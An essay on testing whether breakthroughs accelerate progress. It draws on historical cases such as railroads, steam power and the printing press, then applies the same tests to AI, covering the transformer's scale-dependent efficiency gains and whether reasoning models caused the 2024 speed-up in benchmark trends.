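When progress in a technology speeds up shortly after a breakthrough, the breakthrough may be the cause, but there are other possible explanations. A war or a surge in funding may have produced both the breakthrough and the acceleration. Progress may already have been speeding up. Or knowledge and tools may have advanced so far that the breakthrough and much of the later progress were due anyway.

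If a war or an increase in funding caused both a breakthrough and the acceleration around it, other technologies should have sped up too. Korzekwa notes that conventional explosives improved notably a few years before the first nuclear weapons, after decades of sluggish progress. Nuclear fission can't explain that improvement, but rising demand for weapons might. One test is to look at technologies that the war or the funding would have affected but the breakthrough would not. If they sped up by a similar amount, the breakthrough probably contributed little. In the case of nuclear weapons, the breakthrough clearly mattered, since no chemical explosive improved a thousandfold between 1945 and 1960.

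The test is harder to apply when the common cause is very broad. Korzekwa suggests that steam power may have raised the general pace of economic and technological progress. If so, Atlantic crossings got faster partly because of that general progress. He also thinks that technology as a whole sped up for most of the time between 1700 and about 1950. A historian could then pick almost any date in those years, with or without an invention, and find faster progress after it than before.

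### Progress that was already speeding up

Comparing average rates of improvement before and after an invention can overstate its effect if the rate was already rising. For example, a technology might improve by 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8% in the five years before an invention, and by 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 13% in the five years after it. The average rate rises by five percentage points, from 6% to 11%. But the rate was already rising by one point a year before the invention, and if that trend had continued, the later figures would have been the same without it.

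Korzekwa often found that progress before a famous advance had been fast enough to shrink or remove the jump he was looking for. Public health and the treatment of bacterial infections were improving when penicillin arrived, and doctors already had a drug so much better than earlier ones that people called it the "magic bullet". Electric discharge lamps and the argon flash came before the laser. Steamships cut Atlantic crossing times by a factor of four over roughly a century, during which the first transatlantic telegraph cable was laid and the first transatlantic flight took place.

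His example of the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, shows why the date given to a breakthrough matters. He puts the invention in 1920, after rival processes of 1910 and 1912, the second of which was more than twice as good as the first. But Fritz Haber demonstrated his process in the laboratory in 1909, and the first factory to use it opened in 1913. The rapid progress between 1910 and 1912 therefore came after the breakthrough if we date it from the first demonstration, but before it if we date it from the first practical use.

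In the case of the laser, earlier progress is a weak explanation for the acceleration. Light intensity plateaued after the argon flash, so whatever had sped up its progress in the 1930s and early 1940s had apparently stopped working.

### Breakthroughs that were due anyway

Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on these cases in (Roughly) Daily (2025), thinks heroic inventors are often better seen as the winners of close races. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

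The sociologist Robert Merton went further. In 1961, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones made only once need a special explanation. He qualified this in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), pointing out that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed, so we don't know how many capable people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If a funder decides that duplicate work is wasteful and supports only one team, a discovery that looked inevitable may not happen for years.

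Lists of multiple inventions also can't show how common such inventions are, because the lists leave out inventions that had only one inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts to count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. More than one team had found 2.9% of protein structures, which researchers deposit before publication. The rate was much lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million granted patents, or 0.02%.

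Clancy then estimates how long the world would have waited for a missing discovery. If somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of making it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67%. But more researchers work on problems that look important. Proteins that more than one team solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, which is Clancy's illustration rather than a measurement, the chance of a twenty-year wait falls to 12%. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody could foresee.

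Comparing isolated groups of researchers provides a further check. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed quite different specialities. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Evidently, researchers can miss some useful ideas for decades even when they are well able to discover them.

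A breakthrough that someone else would eventually have made can still matter a great deal if they would have made it much later. Suppose a breakthrough cuts a technology's doubling time from two years to one. If a rival would have made it one month later, the technology ends up about 3% ahead of where it would have been. If it would have taken another seven years, which is roughly how long it takes to reach even odds when the chance of a rival making it is 10% a year, the technology ends up at about eleven times the level it would otherwise have reached. In both cases, the technology eventually improves at the same rate with or without the original inventor.

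Korzekwa's claim is about new methods, not their inventors, so simultaneous invention is evidence against it only if the conditions that made a method possible would have sped up progress even without the method. To judge that, we need to estimate how fast progress would have been if nobody had used the method.

### An economy without railroads

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to estimate, rather than assume, how much the American economy of 1890 would have lost without railroads. His measure, the social saving, is the extra cost of moving the same goods by river, canal and wagon. He also considered canals that Americans might have dug if they had never had railroads.

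Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, report that Fogel estimated the loss of output without railroads at 2.7%. Much of that loss came from land he assumed people would have abandoned. By this estimate, the railroads transformed the country's transport but added about as much output as the economy might gain in a good year.

Economists have often treated a social saving as an upper limit on a technology's benefit. Without railroads, people would have shipped less and bought more from nearby, so their loss should have been smaller than the extra cost of shipping the same goods along the same routes by other means.

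Hornbeck and Rotemberg show that this reasoning fails if the activities that shrink are worth more than they cost. In their census data, a typical county's factories spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of goods they sold. If such factories lost their distant customers and produced $10 million less in goods, only $8 million of inputs would be freed for use elsewhere. The economy would lose the other $2 million, and that loss would not be included in freight bills.

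Railroad companies built lines where they expected growth, so a town that grew after its station opened might have grown anyway. To measure how railroads affected factories, one study calculated each county's access to markets through the whole transport network and controlled for the railroads built nearby. The remaining differences in access come mostly from distant lines, which nobody built for that county's sake. Between 1860 and 1880, a county whose access improved by one standard deviation more than another's gained 20% more in productivity, defined as the value of its output minus the cost of its inputs.

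This comparison can't show the national effect, because some of the growth in well-connected counties came from activity that moved there from other counties. For the national figure they used a model of trade and migration between counties, and the answer depends heavily on what the model holds fixed. The last column below spreads each loss over the sixty years since America's first railroads opened around 1830:

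| What the calculation includes | Loss without railroads in 1890 | Percentage points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel's transport costs | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| Transport costs and lost production, same population | 8.2% | 0.14 |
| Population falls, workers as well off as before | 27% | 0.5 |

The model gives a loss of 5.5% when population stays the same, and the researchers add Fogel's 2.7% to that. The 27% loss assumes that many immigrants would not have come to an America without railroads. This is plausible, but it means much of the 27% comes from the country having fewer people. Another weak point is the gap between the factories' costs and their sales, which would look too wide if the census missed any costs.

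The later study's model also implies, contrary to Fogel, that his extra canals would have made up for only a small part of the loss. Yet even a large loss doesn't show that growth accelerated. If canals had added just as much to growth in the decades before 1830, railroads would have kept growth going without raising its rate.

### Adding up the contribution of steam

Growth accounting avoids inventing a whole economy. It splits actual growth into parts and assigns one part to the new technology. In Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the calculation for British steam power has roughly this form:

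g = sk + γa + other growth

Here g is the growth of output per worker, k is the growth of steam capital per worker, and s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of that capital. The productivity of steam power grows at rate a, and γ is steam power's weight in the economy. For example, if steam capital earns 2% of national income and grows by 5% a year per worker, it adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth before we count any improvement in the engines.

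Crafts measures that improvement by the fall in the cost of steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, the real annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00. British industry had about 9.7 million horsepower in 1910, so the lower cost saved it nearly £38 million that year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

He finds that steam contributed little to growth for most of the industrial revolution:

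| Period | State of the technology | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, uses far less coal than earlier ones | very small |
| 1800–30 | Water still supplies as much power as steam at the end of the period | very small |
| 1830–50 | The railway network begins to grow, but is still small compared with the economy | rising |
| 1850–70 | High-pressure engines spread and railways become a large part of the capital stock | highest |
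| 1870–1910 | Power gets cheaper, but the railway boom is over | past its peak |

By 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock, so even rapid improvement in them could not have raised overall growth much. Steam's largest effect on growth came about eighty years after Watt's engine, and it was smaller than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and telecommunications equipment added to American growth between 1974 and 1990.

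The acceleration attributed to steam was also smaller than once thought. Older estimates showed productivity growth rising from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% a year in 1800–30, but later estimates show only a modest rise.

The main limit of growth accounting, as Crafts makes clear, is that it measures how much of actual growth came through steam, not how much faster growth was because of steam. Without engines, investors would have put some of their money into other things, such as water wheels and canals, which leads the method to overstate what steam caused. But some of their other investments were profitable only because steam existed, which leads the method to understate it.

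The method also leaves out benefits that nobody paid for. Crafts argues that these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. The benefits may have been larger after 1850, for example if better engines let factories cluster in cities. He expects that including them would strengthen his conclusion that steam mattered most in the second half of the century.

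Evidence from American railroads gives some reason to doubt that the missing benefits were small. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railroad owners received only 7% of the return their investment brought to society. If British railways were similar, their share of national income would greatly understate what they added. This affects estimates of the size of steam's contribution more than its timing, because Britain had few railways before 1830.

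### Cities with and without printing presses

If a breakthrough reaches some places before others, researchers can use the places that don't yet have it to estimate what would have happened without it. Printing suits this method because it spread slowly from one city. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press in Mainz around 1450, and few people elsewhere knew how to cast movable type. The earliest known published instructions date from 1540.

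Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compares European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew 60% faster. If a city without a press grew by 30%, a similar city with one would have grown by about 48%. The cities that adopted printing early had not been growing faster beforehand, which makes it less likely that their faster growth continued an earlier trend.

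Printers might still have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrument, something that affects who gets a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get an early press because printers travelled outward from there. Before printing, distance from Mainz had no association with city growth. If cities nearer Mainz grew faster after 1500, and their better chance of getting a press was the only relevant difference, printing must be the cause. Dittmar finds a very large effect with this method too.

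Distance from Mainz may not have affected cities only through printing, since some other influence after 1500 could also have been stronger in closer cities. The Reformation, for example, began in Wittenberg, several hundred kilometres away, but it changed schooling, church property and trade in many of the cities that had early presses. Printing helped to spread the Reformation, so some of its effects may be due to printing, but the instrument can't separate the effects of the two. The absence of any association before 1450 doesn't rule out such later influences.

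Dittmar strengthens his case by checking how presses could have made cities grow. Presses printed hundreds of textbooks on commercial arithmetic, which taught students to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. If these skills made cities grow, presses should have helped most where merchants could use the skills in long-distance trade. Most of the extra growth did come from ports with presses, beyond what either a port or a press could explain alone. Having a local printer also mattered because transporting books about 360 kilometres added 20% to their price.

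A later paper, *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar, 2013), follows more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities and identifies printers who died early, leaving their firms to widows or heirs. A printer's sudden death is unlikely to have much to do with his city's economic prospects, so it is a cleaner way to study a change in printing than the arrival of a press.

None of this measures printing's effect on Europe as a whole. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants. Some of the 60% may therefore come from migrants who would otherwise have moved to a city without a press. Economists who looked at wages and output for whole countries had mostly found little or no effect. The comparison may also understate the effect of printing, because cities without presses could still benefit from imported books and ideas.

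### Many breakthroughs at once

However carefully somebody studies the printing press, it remains a single breakthrough. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, looked for breakthroughs across American patents from 1840 to 2010. They had software compare the wording of each patent with the wording of earlier and later ones. A patent scores highly if it differs from what came before but resembles what came after:

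score = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

If a patent has a total similarity of 30 to later patents and 10 to earlier ones, its score is 3. A patent with equal totals scores 1, since it belongs to a line of work that was already well established. The researchers counted the highest-scoring patents as breakthroughs and found that productivity tended to grow faster after a large number of them appeared, both in the whole economy and in individual industries.

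This is closer to the evidence needed for Korzekwa's claim, because nobody picked the inventions for being famous or the industries for having sped up. But the score uses information from after the invention. Suppose a government spends heavily on radio, and engineers file thousands of radio patents over the next few years. An ordinary radio patent from just before the boom may then resemble many later ones and count as a breakthrough, although it did not cause the boom. If the same spending also raises productivity, the data will show a breakthrough followed by faster growth, with no causal link between them.

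Comparing industries can remove influences that affect all of them equally, such as a general boom, but not a surge of money or demand in one industry. So the patent study shows that breakthroughs, on this definition, predict faster growth well. To show that they cause it, a researcher would need a reason why one industry got a breakthrough and another did not, comparable to the distance from Mainz.

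### Removing one cause at a time

Fogel could only estimate what would happen without an innovation, but engineers can test it. In a removal experiment, they take one innovation out of a working system, leave the rest unchanged and measure how much worse the system performs. Developers of language models do this with individual training methods. Because the engineers control what changes, the experiment measures the innovation's causal effect directly, but it doesn't establish a unique way to divide credit among the innovations.

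A hypothetical factory makes one unit an hour. A new machine doubles its output, and so does a new way of organising the work.

| What the factory has | Units an hour |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| New machine only | 2 |
| New organisation only | 2 |
| Both | 4 |

Suppose a new machine and a new way of organising work each double output, so that together they raise it from one unit to four. If we remove the machine, output falls from four to two, so the machine seems to account for two of the three units gained. Removing the new way of organising work also reduces output by two. The two losses add up to four, one more than the whole gain. With three such changes, output would rise from one to eight, and removing any one of them would reduce it by four. The losses would then add up to twelve, compared with a total gain of seven.

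The order in which we add the machine and the organisation also matters. Whichever comes first adds one unit, and the other adds two. The machine's share of the gain is therefore a third if it comes first and two-thirds if it comes second, and we can't tell from the table which is right. One convention, which economists call the Shapley value, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders, giving each 1.5 units. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but we learn nothing more about the factory from it.

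In this example, a logarithmic scale removes the problem. Each change adds one doubling, whichever comes first, so each gets half the credit. But this works only if the effects multiply exactly. Suppose the machine is useless until the factory reorganises. It then adds no doublings if it comes first and one if it comes second, so its share again depends on the order chosen. Electric motors showed a similar dependence, bringing their largest gains only after owners rebuilt their plants.

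Removing one cause at a time leads us to underestimate causes that can replace each other. If we remove only Bell or only Gray from history, the other still invents the telephone with almost no delay, but removing both would delay it by years. Testing each inventor separately would therefore lead us to conclude, wrongly, that neither was responsible for the telephone.

Fogel's question has the same difficulty. An estimate of the railroads' effect depends on whether we also leave out the canals that might have replaced them and the immigrants who might not have come without them. It also depends on how long people have had to adapt to not having railroads. If all the railroads had vanished overnight in 1890, cities that had grown up around them would have run short of food within days, but if America had never had railroads, people would have built those cities elsewhere.

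Removing a method at one date shows how much the level of performance falls without it. Finding an acceleration requires repeating the removal at later dates. If the loss is 10% in every year tested, the method brought a one-time gain. If the loss is 10% in the first year, 19% in the second and 27% in the third, performance is pulling further ahead of what it would have been without the method, so the method is making progress faster.

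### A short checklist

Anyone who attributes an acceleration to a breakthrough should be able to answer five questions:

1. Timing: did the pace change after people began to use the new method, and had it been steady until then? A long delay is acceptable if something explains it, such as the eighty years it took to make steam engines cheap.
2. Comparison group: did similar places or technologies without the method keep to their old pace? If they did, had growth simply moved from them to the others?
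3. Size of effect: was the method widespread enough, and its advantage large enough, to produce the whole change? Equipment that makes up 1.5% of a country's capital rarely transforms its growth.
4. Mechanism: can we observe the steps between the breakthrough and the faster progress, and was the effect largest where those steps should matter most?
5. Rival causes: what else changed at about the same time, and what would we expect to see if that had been responsible instead?

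## Did new methods speed up AI progress?

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Until 2017, the leading models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. That year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which makes the transformer an obvious candidate for a breakthrough that accelerated AI progress.

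One way to measure the effect of new methods is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much computation to reach the same performance. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. That looks like a steady trend that many small inventions might produce. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind it.

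The researchers first experimented on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They replaced one modern component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Component | What it affects | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier normalisation | Where the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87× |
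| AdamW | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | The function that individual units apply | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05× |

The components achieved less together than even these modest figures suggest. When the researchers restored four older components at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much computation, although multiplying the separate results predicts 3.55 times. If a component was designed to work with the others, removing it alone makes it look more valuable than it is. The researchers compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T.

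The whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer raised efficiency 7.9-fold in these small networks. Including published estimates for better training data, better ways of splitting text into units, and one further design change brings the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000-fold.

### A gain that grows with scale

Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of many sizes. A language model's error falls as developers use more computation, but it can't fall below a certain floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The distance from the floor roughly follows

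L − E = AC^(−α)

Here L is the error, E is the floor, C is the computation used in training, and A and α are constants that depend on the method. The researchers estimated α at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Transformers with the older components had an α of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed it.

Using ten times as much computation reduces the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer. To match a transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better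 one. At the scale of the largest models of 2017, the researchers estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold.

One invention can turn steady growth in computing into faster progress. The computation used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the gap between a model's error and the error floor would shrink by 9% a year for an LSTM, halving in a little over seven years, and by 12% a year for a transformer, halving in a little over five.

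In the equation that separates jumps from accelerations, a component that saves the same share of computation at every scale adds only to c, the jump. The transformer also adds to d, the change in slope, but only while computing budgets keep growing. If they stopped growing, its advantage would stay at the level it had reached.

The other change that mattered more at larger scales was how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model bigger. With ten times the computation, a developer following this advice would make the model about 5.4 times as big and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each in this case, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis.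 According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, following the 2020 advice wastes almost no computation at 10¹⁹ operations, but takes about 1.8 times as much as necessary at 10²¹ and about 7 times as much at 10²³.

Extending these results to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
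| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The shares count doublings because the gains multiply. The transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88%.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments used around 10¹⁷ operations or less, and the training budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger. If the true gap between the two values of α is 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be as low as 485-fold or as high as about 36,000-fold, though the two large changes would still account for most of it. A more serious problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. It's also unclear how many developers followed the 2020 advice.

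*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, uses an earlier version of these estimates to work out how fast efficiency would have grown with fixed computing budgets. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as budgets grew. If budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the transformer. The essay also points out that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. They assumed that it doubles efficiency at every scale, but two other studies estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that keep growing with computation.

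### Progress relative to what?

When a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method we compare it with. Suppose developers keep training mixture-of-experts transformers with more computation each year and nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at two. If the advantage over an LSTM starts at 100, to take a round number, the record would look like this:

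| Year | Efficiency compared with an LSTM | Efficiency compared with an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 433 | 2 |
| 4 | 706 | 2 |

A researcher could correctly report rapid algorithmic progress by comparing models with the LSTM, or none by comparing the same models with the ordinary transformer. The steady eight-month doubling time may therefore come more from one large invention and steadily growing budgets than from a regular supply of inventions.

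Better training data could also have produced much of the measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't detect the effect of better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that combined seven sets of training methods with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Based on performance on ten fairly easy tests, newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and newer methods raised it 3.7-fold. The experiment didn't measure the gain from the transformer, which appeared before 2019.

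Switching to newer data and newer methods together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so the two gains overlap. The models were also small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text too. They add that many methods helped mainly by stopping large training runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

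So the transformer probably accelerated progress in predicting text, if the LSTM results extrapolate. But people usually want to know how well a model does useful work, and the best-documented acceleration in that came seven years after the transformer.

### The speed-up of 2024

Two measures cover enough models to show whether AI progress sped up. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. An old model and a new one may have few tests in common, since developers stop using tests that have become too easy, so the index compares them indirectly through the other models and tests in the data. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

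The points have no natural unit, but an index that Epoch built for mathematics in the same style helps to explain them. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a steepness a for each question, so that

odds of a correct answer = e^(a(θ − b))

Each extra point on this kind of ability index multiplies the odds of a correct answer to a given question by the same factor. A straight line over time therefore resembles constant percentage growth, and if the line gets steeper, progress has accelerated.

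METR gives AI models tasks, mainly in software and research, and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026 METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The second estimate is rough, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

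METR's doubling times depend on both the starting date and the set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using older results for early models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold a year. One that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

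Some of the difference comes from changes to the tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher estimates for new ones make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but it has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and it estimates the times for the rest.

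Epoch AI fitted a line with one change in slope to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the increase runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. This line scored better than a straight line on BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters, in about 80% of resampled datasets. The same kind of fit to METR's series gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

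This is reasonable evidence of a change, but it comes from only 17 record-setting models. Epoch also tried 5,000 possible break dates and compared the broken line only with a straight line, so the trend could be a smooth curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more demanding test. It compares eight descriptions of progress: a straight line, a line that may have one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen at different rates. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before answering. The first two, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024.

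Epoch AI fitted each description to the early data and used it to predict later results. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the descriptions mainly by the errors in their predictions for the next six months. It also prepared the data in several ways, partly so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

| Measure | Best description |
|---|---|
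| ECI | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| METR time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | Separate lines |
| WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models brought a jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The categories also benefit from hindsight, because a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, which nobody had yet released.

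Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers haven't concentrated on such conditions. Alternatively, the data may cover too little time to reveal a change, since they begin only about a year before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so we can't assume that AI improved equally quickly at work that is harder to check.

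### A recovery as well as an acceleration

Part of the speed-up is probably a recovery from a slow year. In the data behind Epoch AI's break estimate, the best score rose from 104 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. It rose by less than one point over the next eleven and a half months. If these scores are accurate, the 15.5 points a year that followed only returned progress to about its earlier pace, as often happens when a technology leaves a plateau. But the early scores are very uncertain. The interval for the 2021 model runs from 82 to 110.

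METR's series also has a pause after GPT-4. On the newer tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the March version. Growth measured from the start of 2024 therefore starts at the end of a pause, but a recovery can't explain the whole change here. On METR's older tasks, the horizon doubled about every 200 days between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and it has doubled every 109 days since 2024.

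The new pace has also lasted. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose linearly, by 14 points a year, from September 2024 to June 2026, the date of the latest record in its data. Its earlier fit, which used no data from 2026, gave a similar slope of 15.5 points a year. If progress had kept accelerating, the later records should have risen above the line. They did not, which favours a break followed by a new steady rate, at least over this period.

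### Were reasoning models the cause?

The timing seems to be evidence against reasoning models having caused the break in the ECI. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the first reasoning model appeared.

One blogger found something similar in METR's series by removing a random fifth of the record-setting models, thousands of times, and finding the best-fitting break each time. The median break was in late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. The earliest 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier, and 95% fell before mid-May 2024. Epoch had dated the break in METR's series to October, so even the order of events depends on which models an analyst includes and how they fit the lines.

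The blogger first considered three explanations for the acceleration. Training on human preferences started too early to explain it, because OpenAI had used it in a model released in January 2022. A secret technique seemed unlikely, since one important enough to change the trend for so long would probably have become known. The main weakness of the third explanation, step-by-step reasoning, was that o1-preview came out months after the estimated break. After fitting separate lines to models with and without such reasoning, the blogger came to see it as a good explanation, though developers might have increased reinforcement learning at the same time.

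The early break dates are weaker evidence than they appear. Epoch AI's method forces the two lines to meet at the break, so it can't represent a jump. If reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper slope in September 2024, the method would have to start the steeper line several months earlier for it to reach the new level by September.

The separate trends in Epoch AI's later analysis show roughly how early a forced break could fall. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at 132.6. The reasoning line rises about 7.8 points a year faster, so the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A forced break in April is therefore compatible with a change that happened entirely in September.

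Better evidence for an earlier start comes from the non-reasoning models themselves. Epoch gives their slope as 6 points a year, but that is an average of two very different years:

| Period | Change in the best non-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 126.2 to 126.5 |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | 126.5 to 137.6 |

The best non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the second year. Developers might have achieved some of this gain by training them on answers from reasoning models, but 3.5 points came by June 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model. Choosing these periods after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast, and the margins of error for the models of early 2024 are several points wide. But if non-reasoning models had continued to improve by 11 points a year, the arrival of reasoning models would have been mostly a one-time jump, with only a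 small change in the rate of improvement.

Reasoning and non-reasoning models were both setting records for too short a time to show whether reasoning caused the difference in their rates of progress. Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its two categories overlap for less than six months. Of the 13 reasoning models used to estimate the slope of 14 points a year, 11 came out after that overlap. The two slopes therefore mostly cover different years, and anything else that changed between those years could explain the difference.

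Pairs of models built on the same base allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, less than four weeks later. R1 took about 18% more computation to train than V3, according to Epoch AI's estimates. It scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and V3 scores 133.1. The 6.6-point gain equals about a year of progress at the average rate for non-reasoning models.

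Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025, one for quick answers and one for extended reasoning. The quick version scores 139.0 and the reasoning version 144.8, a difference of 5.7 points before rounding. The reasoning version's advantage was about the same size as DeepSeek's six months earlier.

These pairs are good evidence that reasoning training brings a jump. The advantage would have to keep growing to produce a lasting acceleration, and it didn't grow between these pairs. But two pairs from different companies can't rule out growth, especially since the quick-answer versions may also have benefited from reinforcement learning. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 15 points more than GPT-5.5 Instant. If those two models share a base, the advantage of reasoning has grown a great deal.

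### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and better data

The term "reasoning models" covers several changes that arrived together. Epoch AI lists more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and models that write out their reasoning. Each change could have affected progress differently.

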